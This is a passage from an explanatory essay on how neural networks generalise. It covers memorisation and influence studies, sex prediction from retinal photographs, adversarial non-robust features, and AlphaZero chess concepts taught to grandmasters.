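Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided the formula's assumptions by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures in a collection. For any one picture, some of the networks had seen it and others had not, so a single set of training runs was enough to measure every picture:

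memorisation = share of networks that classify the picture correctly after training on it − share that do so without having seen it

They measured a training picture's influence on a test picture in the same way, by counting how many networks classified the test picture correctly. They trained 4,000 networks on the MNIST digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (a collection of small photographs in 100 categories) and 2,000 on ImageNet.

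Pictures with a memorisation score near 0 are typical of their category, while those with a score near 1 are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

To find out why, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures in the same category. In each pair, the network had memorised the training picture (a score of at least 0.25), and training on that picture raised the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

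| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs reduced accuracy on the 888 test pictures from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. The two pictures in a pair usually look alike. Where the influence is above 0.4, they are mostly near-duplicates or come from the same set of photographs, which is an accident of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the pairs have a lower influence, and these are mostly separate photographs of similar things.

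Feldman had predicted such a result in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), with an argument about the long tail of rare cases. If a thousand rare kinds of picture each make up 1 in 10,000 of all pictures, together they make up 10%, and a training set of 10,000 pictures will contain exactly one example of about 370 of them. A network that treated one-off examples as noise would get those 370 kinds wrong and lose about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. A mislabelled picture is also a one-off, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a useful one, so a network that memorises the useful ones has to memorise the mistakes too.

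The argument assumes that the rare kinds differ too much for one rule to cover them, as with Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons. The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are good evidence that photographs are partly like this. Networks of several designs memorised much the same CIFAR-100 pictures, so the dependence on particular examples seems to come mainly from the data.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments with language also support it. The survey adds that memorising may do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the mathematical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine what they have memorised from rare examples. If so, a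 rare example could help with inputs that don't closely resemble it.

These results support Weinberger's view for a minority of answers. For 774 test pictures in CIFAR-100, a correct answer depended heavily on one particular training picture, and resemblance to that picture is not a rule anyone can apply elsewhere. But more than 90% of the test pictures had no such training picture, and almost no test pictures of digits had one.

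### Many documents with a little influence each

Training a large language model thousands of times would be too expensive, so researchers use the formula. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would be a table with 52 billion rows and as many columns. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximated H, partly by treating the layers as independent of each other, and estimated influences in four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

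On the study's scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage in the training data would make the model about 2.7 times as likely to produce a given response. In the eight responses plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. But the search covered millions of passages, so that 1% still amounted to tens of thousands. Famous quotations were an exception. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential passages all contained that sentence.

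The kind of training passage that influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. One question was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, one influential passage was a legal text about the clips on a lift, which shares only the word "clips" with the problem. For the largest, the most influential passages were worked solutions to other mathematical problems. Similarly, the English passages that most influenced two English responses had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those responses in the smallest model, but had more in the larger ones.

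A larger model therefore seems to draw on what passages share beyond their wording, as one would hope of a generalisation. However, the order of phrases still matters. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages all mentioned the office before the name. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of such phrases in test passages, the influence dropped to nearly zero. A person who reads that Washington was the first president also learns who the first president was, but this evidence suggests that the models learned much less about one order from the other.

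### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual and mathematical questions. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of the line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

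The answers to factual questions often appeared in one of the most influential documents, but the answers to mathematical questions almost never did. This was true even when the researchers counted answers whose steps were split across documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
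| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The data did contain answers to individual steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A search of part of the collection found them in documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents often contained a procedure, such as a few lines of JavaScript that calculate a slope by dividing the difference in height between two points by the horizontal distance. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. There was mostly no such correlation between factual questions.

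The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums with small numbers, and they describe their results as evidence, not proof. In the larger model, the top documents unexpectedly held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. The researchers suggest a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also think noise could explain the result.

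If the main finding is right, it weakens the claim that learned generalisations are tied to particulars. The height of Mount Everest is a single fact, so a model has to get it from documents that state it. The method for finding a slope is a generalisation, and the documents that influenced the model's answers there involved many different numbers. Some of those documents state the rule, but the model may not use it as written. Researchers who looked inside language models found that they do not add numbers by the method taught in school.

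### How far to trust the estimates

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions have often predicted poorly what happens when someone retrains a neural network. Their own estimates cover only how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from one passage while a penalty kept its parameters and other outputs close to their present values. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training. The switch from memorising to the clock procedure in modular addition was one such reorganisation.

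More recent work adds to these doubts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses retraining as the gold standard to compare several methods on a small image classifier. All of them did better when there were fewer examples to score, which suggests they may be less accurate when ranking millions of documents.

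*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier studies of language models, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A document might score highly because of another feature that usually accompanies that property. A page that calculates slopes, for example, might score highly because of how it lays out its steps. Ruis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, the correlations mostly disappeared. But they also found that the formatting of the steps explained some of the original correlation.

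Researchers have since designed stricter tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) teaches models invented facts and arbitrary rules. A model can learn an invented fact only from the documents that state it, so a good attribution method should rank those documents first. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) follows an example's effect through every step of training to calculate the exact rate at which an output changes with the example's weight. It then checks the resulting prediction by retraining with the data in the same order. These predictions hold only under training recipes in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

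Another approach starts by retraining models on random parts of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers then fit a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. An approximation called TRAK needs only a few trained models and does about as well.

All this makes it risky to say that a language model gave an answer because of one particular document. The contrast between facts and procedures is better supported because it rests on patterns across many questions, although a bias in the method could still affect them all. It is also consistent with a different kind of experiment in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract procedural data. This shows that training on procedures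 can help models learn from very different material, but it doesn't show that Cohere's models learned to calculate slopes that way.

### Every network as a sum over its examples

These methods look for the few examples that matter most. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a claim about all of them together. Gradient descent is the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that Nielsen used for his digit network. Domingos argues that any network trained this way approximately computes a weighted comparison between the new input, x, and every training example:

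output for x ≈ b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here b is the output of the untrained network, K(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between x and training example i, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on that example pushed the network to change during training.

The proof follows the training from start to finish. Each step changes the parameters to reduce the errors on the training examples, which also changes the output for x. That change is large if the parameters that most affect the output for x are also the ones that most affect the outputs for the examples. The overlap between x and one example is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's effect on the output for x multiplied by its effect on the output for the example. K is this overlap added up over the whole of training.

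The formula is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. Domingos thinks real steps are usually small enough for a good approximation, but leaves open what happens when they are not, and whether the result covers other variants of gradient descent. In an ordinary kernel machine, an older type of model that compares inputs with stored examples, the weights are fixed. Here aᵢ and b change with x, so nobody can work them out once and reuse them. Calculating K also requires the network's parameters at every stage of training. Using the formula to get an answer would therefore take far more computation than running the finished network.

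Domingos concludes that networks mostly store and match their examples, and doubts that they discover new ways of representing data. The formula does not establish this, because a simple rule can also take the form of a weighted sum over examples. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one adjustable number, and the training examples pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. The best value for the number is 2. For the input 10, one can write the model's answer as a sum over the three training answers:

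2 × 10/14 + 4 × 20/14 + 6 × 30/14 = 20

Each training example's weight is the new input multiplied by that example's input, divided by 14 (1² + 2² + 3²). But the model can be described much more briefly, without mentioning the examples, as doubling its input. It would have learned the same rule from any two of them, so removing one would not change its answers. For many of the unusual photographs in CIFAR-100, however, removing one training picture makes a large difference to the answer. Domingos's formula has the same form in both cases, so it cannot show whether a network has learned a general rule or depends on particular examples.

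## Reading sex from retinal photographs: a pattern doctors had not seen

In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a network could tell whether a patient was a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors had examined retinas since the mid-1800s without noticing a difference they could use to do this. Anyone can check whether a network has added two numbers correctly or recognised a cat, but even an eye doctor could not check this network's answer by looking at the photograph.

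### What the network could do

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) used about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. The network had 22 million parameters, and the researchers averaged the outputs of ten copies trained on the same data.

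They measured the network's success by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and on 999 from EyePACS.

An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% if the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width. Later papers often describe the result as 97% accuracy, but judging a single photograph is harder than choosing between two.

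The network also estimated patients' ages to within 3.26 years on average in the UK Biobank test, where guessing the average age every time gave an error of 7.06 years. It predicted blood pressure somewhat better than guessing too, which is less surprising because high blood pressure damages the vessels of the eye. Heart attacks, the retinal prediction that interested Weinberger in 2025, were harder to predict. The AUC for heart attacks and similar events within five years was 0.70, against 0.72 for a standard risk calculator, and adding the network to the calculator did not improve its predictions.

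The prediction of sex surprised eye doctors most, because they knew of no reason sex should show in the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that people who had spent their careers looking at retinas would have found this inconceivable. The prediction has no medical use, since doctors already know their patients' sex. But most medical datasets record sex, so researchers have plenty of labelled photographs for studying how a network finds something experts have missed.

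Korot and colleagues trained a network with an automated service that requires no programming. The network's AUC was 0.93 and its accuracy 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%, mainly because many of these patients had disease at the fovea, the small central pit that gives the sharpest vision. The network correctly classified 85.4% of the eyes without such disease and 69.4% of the eyes with it. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.94 in Singapore.

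So the pattern holds beyond one collection of photographs, though it might still have nothing to do with retinas. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that explanations suggested by colleagues included traces of mascara. A network that detected mascara could pass all of these tests if women wear it more often than men in each place.

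### Where in the photograph

Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a prediction. Three eye doctors examined 100 maps for each prediction without being told which prediction it was. They found that 78% of the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted the blood vessels. The maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the main one, so the main network may also have relied on other features.

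Dieck and colleagues used a more direct method on their own network, which was 82.9% accurate. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the answer in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, around the fovea, did so in about half.

A third approach is to build a network that can use only local evidence. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used one that scores small patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores. It did about as well as the type of network that Poplin and colleagues had used. Patches from the optic disc mostly indicated male, and patches from the macula mostly indicated female. Because this network never compares patches, the task can evidently be done without measuring anything that spans the retina, such as the distance from the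 disc to the fovea, though other networks may still measure such things.

All three methods give only a location. A doctor who knows that the optic disc matters still doesn't know whether to look at its shape or its colour.

### What differs

Researchers can look for differences between men's and women's retinas by measuring features that might differ. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistic regression formula based on 42 measurements, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine places. In this group's studies, women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener area around the disc.

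Yamashita and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.4% for the formula in people over 40 and compare it with 97% for the network. They measured accuracy by the AUC, so the comparison is fair, but the formula probably classifies only 73% of single photographs correctly. They used medical knowledge to choose the formula's measurements, so the network may use different ones.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, started from a network instead. They trained one on healthy eyes and had a program alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these pictures and from attention maps, the researchers wrote down 14 specific hypotheses. Nine of them held on 100 new photographs, and five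 of those nine held again on another 400:

- The vessels in men's retinas form more nodes, which are roughly the points where vessels fork.
- They have more branches.
- Their total length is greater.
- They cover more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side nearer the temple.
- The area around the optic disc is darker in men.

These differences are real but small. In the 400 photographs, men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, with a typical spread of about 55 within each sex. Given one man's retina and one woman's, someone who always picked the one with more nodes would find the man about 58% of the time. In the first 100 photographs the gap had been 44 nodes instead of 17, which shows why the second test was necessary.

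A doctor who sees patients one at a time would hardly notice a difference of this size. But about 80 clues as weak as the number of nodes would together be enough for an AUC of 0.97, if they were independent of one another. Nobody has found 80, and three of the five above largely repeat one another, since a retina with more forks will usually have more branches too. Still, the calculation shows that a highly accurate pattern need not contain any single striking difference. A rule based on such a pattern would be long, but it would only involve adding up the clues, whereas the vein pattern in Weinberger's imagined retinal scan matters only in combination with 50 other factors.

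A network needs a lot of photographs to pick out weak clues, which may explain why the results depend so much on the size of the training set:

| Method | Photographs | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 (two test sets) |
| Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements | 1,653 | 0.80 |

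These studies tested different patients, so small differences between their results mean little. The formula probably needed far fewer photographs because people had already decided what to measure. But with enough data the networks clearly did better, so they must use something that the 42 measurements leave out.

### Can people learn to see it?

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could use the differences they had found between men's and women's retinas. They showed 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's and one woman's, to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of such photographs, and asked which was the man's. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, little better than guessing. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, reading descriptions of the differences and practising on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after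 each. Afterwards the doctors scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

The AUC is also a score on pairs, so these figures can be compared directly with those in the table. The participants did about as well as the small network that had supplied the hypotheses, but far worse than Poplin and colleagues' network. It is less certain that the written descriptions caused the improvement, because no comparison group practised without reading them. Participants may have picked up other clues from the answers.

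The doctors' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sexing day-old chicks, a skill that had taken professionals years to master. Novices quickly did as well as the professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, so the hard part in such cases is finding the feature.

Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. They taught people to look at the angle between the vessels on the nose side of the optic disc, gave them 50 practice photographs, and tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and the best reached about 70%. This was a harder test because they saw one photograph at a time, but both scores are still far below the 82.9% that the researchers' own network achieved.

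*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, published in August 2025, reports that networks can also tell sex from eyes with diabetic damage, and still describes the difference as one that eye doctors can't detect without training. In March 2026, Yamashita and colleagues wrote that the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive and that their own measurements may not fully capture how the sexes differ.

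### Patterns that people cannot perceive

The networks may use some patterns that people cannot perceive at all. The best-known evidence that such patterns exist comes from ordinary photographs. A very small, carefully chosen change to the pixels of a dog picture can make a network classify it as a cat, although a person sees no difference. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many had assumed that they worked because of a defect in the network.

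Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation on CIFAR10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a network would put it in a different category, chosen at random.
2. They relabelled it with that category, so a dog that the network took for a cat now had the label "cat".
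3. They trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, and a network that learned only what people can see in these photographs would have learned nothing useful. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, all the photographs in a category got the same wrong label, so that, for example, everything visible about dogs was paired with one wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. A network trained on the original photographs got 95.3%.

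The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They help a network predict the right category, but a slight change to the picture can erase or reverse them.

It is less clear whether people are completely blind to them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial pictures. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the pictures.

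The features may also be less general than the relabelling experiment suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them on networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise. The non-robust features were of little use there, whereas the features people can see remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features suit one way of training, and doubt that they are really useful. The original result stands, since the features did predict the labels of new photographs, but the later tests count against the idea that networks trained on labels have found something about cats that any good observer would need to know.

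None of the retinal studies above repeated the relabelling experiment, so nobody can say how much of the sex pattern is of this kind. Some of it isn't, because people can see vessels and colours once they know where to look. Korot and colleagues' network was still right about 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too unclear to assess. The researchers think the network used tiny variations in brightness that people probably can't distinguish. It might equally have used broad differences in colour, which survive blurring well.

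People may miss a pattern because they cannot see it at all, or because they see every part of it without noticing a small average difference. Better measurements and training can help them notice such a difference. They would have to rely on an instrument to detect a pattern they cannot see, as they do for ultraviolet light.

### Would a full account explain why retinas differ?

If researchers found the whole pattern and wrote it down as a list of 80 measurements, they would know how men's and women's retinas differ, but they might still not know why.

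The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks this second gap is usually the important one. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the two, not the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's very simple model of segregation. Households on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours are like them, and the grid soon divides into separate areas even if nobody wants that. Anyone can follow each step, but the model shows only how segregation could arise. People need evidence about real households to know whether it does arise that way. By contrast, a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can be very complicated and still help doctors understand the disease, because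 they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous.

The retinal case fits her argument well, since the clues about causes come from outside the network. Yamashita and colleagues report that retinal measurements predicted children's sex with 56.3% accuracy at an average age of 8.5 and 73.1% at 11.5, which suggests that sex hormones play a part. They also found that people of either sex with more typically male retinas tend to have longer eyes. Their evidence of a link to illness was less conclusive. Women over 50 with high blood pressure or diabetes had more typically female retinas, but when they analysed sex, age, smoking and illness together, only sex had a clear effect.

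Dieck and colleagues used their network to test another possible cause. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no such patchwork, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with the syndrome as female. The researchers were therefore able to reject the patchwork explanation just by running the network, without understanding how it worked.

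In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions Sullivan's comparison of learned models with simple theoretical ones such as Schelling's. Jensen instead treats learned models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. Kepler's ellipses were a model of this kind, and they described the regularity that Newton had to explain.

The best reply to Sullivan is that a biologist can't look for the cause of a difference nobody has identified. Newton could use Kepler's ellipses because he could read them, whereas the retinal network mostly shows that some difference exists. Delavari and colleagues found their five differences by examining what their network responded to, and only then could anyone ask why men's retinal vessels fork more often. Nobody can yet ask such a question about whatever raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.97, so the network's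 complexity is part of what keeps the link uncertain here.

Sullivan could answer that researchers can gather much of the evidence without examining the network's inner workings. To test the mascara theory, for instance, they could photograph the same people with and without make-up and compare the network's predictions. But that works only for explanations somebody has already thought of.

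## Chess: teaching grandmasters what a network has learned

The people who learned to tell men's retinas from women's had written descriptions to help them, but chess players often learn without any. A coach sets several puzzles on one theme, such as giving up a piece for an attack, and after enough of them the pupil starts to notice the same idea in new positions. Neither has to state the idea precisely enough for it to serve as a rule. If people can learn from a network in this way, they might learn a generalisation that nobody can state and then use it without the network.

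### How AlphaZero learned the game

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. The programs that first beat world champions relied largely on chess knowledge that experts had written into them. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules but no human games or advice on strategy, and it still became much stronger than any person.

The chess program has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search looks ahead by trying promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and examining the better lines further.

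Before training, the network's choices are little better than guesses. Searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured. It also brings the network's forecasts closer to the actual results of the games. The network gradually learns to predict what the search would have found, which improves the next round of searches.

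### Familiar ideas inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They fitted linear readouts for more than a hundred concepts, such as whether a player is in check or could capture the opponent's queen. Many of the readouts were accurate on new positions after the network was trained, but did badly before training. The researchers also tried to predict the network's forecasts using only the difference between the players' numbers of each kind of piece. The best-fitting piece values were close to those beginners learn, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

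Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He could describe much of the progress in ordinary chess terms. The version from step 16,000 valued the pieces only crudely, and the version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. Later versions were better at predicting which attacks on the king would succeed.

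These familiar concepts account for only part of the network. Most of the readouts stopped improving about halfway through its 20 main layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns that an automatic search found in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The later layers might contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that a linear readout misses.

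### Searching for ideas that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find such ideas and teach them to people. A preprint of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.

The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was only 75 rating points ahead, which means it would score about 61% against the other, so the difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search selected with worse lines it had also explored.

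They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations. This is a list of weights, v, with one for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations is the position's score, written v · z. The researchers looked for the list with the smallest total weight that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(worse line, step t) for every t

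Suppose a layer had only three activations. At one step they are 4, 7, 1 in the preferred line and 4, 2, 3 in the worse one. At the next step they are 2, 8, 5 and 3, 2, 3. Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line both times, so the search would put all the weight on that one. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so the search has to rule that out. The real layers have 16,384 activations, and the search leaves most of them out by keeping the total weight small.

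This produces a great many candidates, some of which are familiar ideas or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil:

1. They collected other positions where the preferred line scored higher than a worse line in the concept's direction.
2. They chose the latest version of the network that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
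3. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions.
4. They tested it on the rest.

Pupil networks that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a pupil could reach a level on that concept that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But 97.6% of the candidate concepts did not pass this stage.

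The researchers then tested for novelty by running the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. For example, if the activations from human games varied only from north to south, while those from AlphaZero's games also varied from east to west, a concept pointing east would count as new. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

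The novelty test measures what people know only indirectly, through what they play. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player studied three or four that no other player did. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept, with AlphaZero's move as the right answer. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together.

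| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, but eleven more correct answers among four people is not much evidence. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If study had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for this pattern of rises and falls. The gain is therefore less certain than they suggest, though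 probably not due to chance.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish, because all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions and there was no comparison group. They may have got used to the task, or learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers and so distrusted the natural move. The researchers raise the second possibility, but think such experienced players already look for unobvious moves habitually. Testing the players on concepts they had not studied would have helped to settle the question. If they had improved just as much on those, the gain would have come from general practice.

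Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say larger ones are needed. Larger studies will be difficult if the pupils have to be world champions, although weaker players might be able to learn the same ideas if taught differently.

### A concept without a description

The method selects puzzles for each concept but does not describe what they have in common. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. This allowed White to give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and then quietly improve the position of the other pieces. White stands better after this exchange if the pawn is on h6, but would be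 losing otherwise.

Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, but it covers only one position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king several moves later. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit much of good chess, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

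The researchers measured how strongly the new concept was connected to concepts that already have names, and found links to gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces. A player can tell from these links roughly what kind of idea it is, but not when to apply it.

Good coaches, too, may recognise at once that a sacrifice will work without being able to give a rule that separates it from the ones that fail. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. They pass it on through examples, and Schut and colleagues chose puzzles partly because chess teachers already use them this way. Traditional expertise also includes generalisations that nobody has written down, so Weinberger's contrast between traditional and machine-learned generalisations is weaker for skills like chess than for laws like Newton's.

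The comparison with coaching has limits. A coach knows which idea a set of puzzles is meant to teach and can correct a pupil who picks up the wrong one. Nobody could do that for the grandmasters, because the idea existed only as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They also could not ask why a different move fails, as a pupil can, because they saw only fixed continuations. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in future studies.

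If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they can now apply them at the board without AlphaZero, which they needed only to supply the puzzles and answers for the lessons. But anything they learned was a small part of what the network had learned, and even after studying they missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

### A very short description of AlphaZero

The Alignment Research Center's essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to describe everything AlphaZero learned. The program contains the rules of the game and the training procedure. The seed starts the computer's random-number generator, and so fixes the network's initial parameters and every later random choice. Anyone who ran the program with the same seed, and reproduced the arithmetic exactly, would get the same network.

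This doesn't work for most models. The recipe for Nielsen's digit network is much longer than the network because it has to include the training images, but AlphaZero generates its own games from the rules. Even if chess, like Go, has no compact set of rules for playing well, a compact program can still produce a very strong player.

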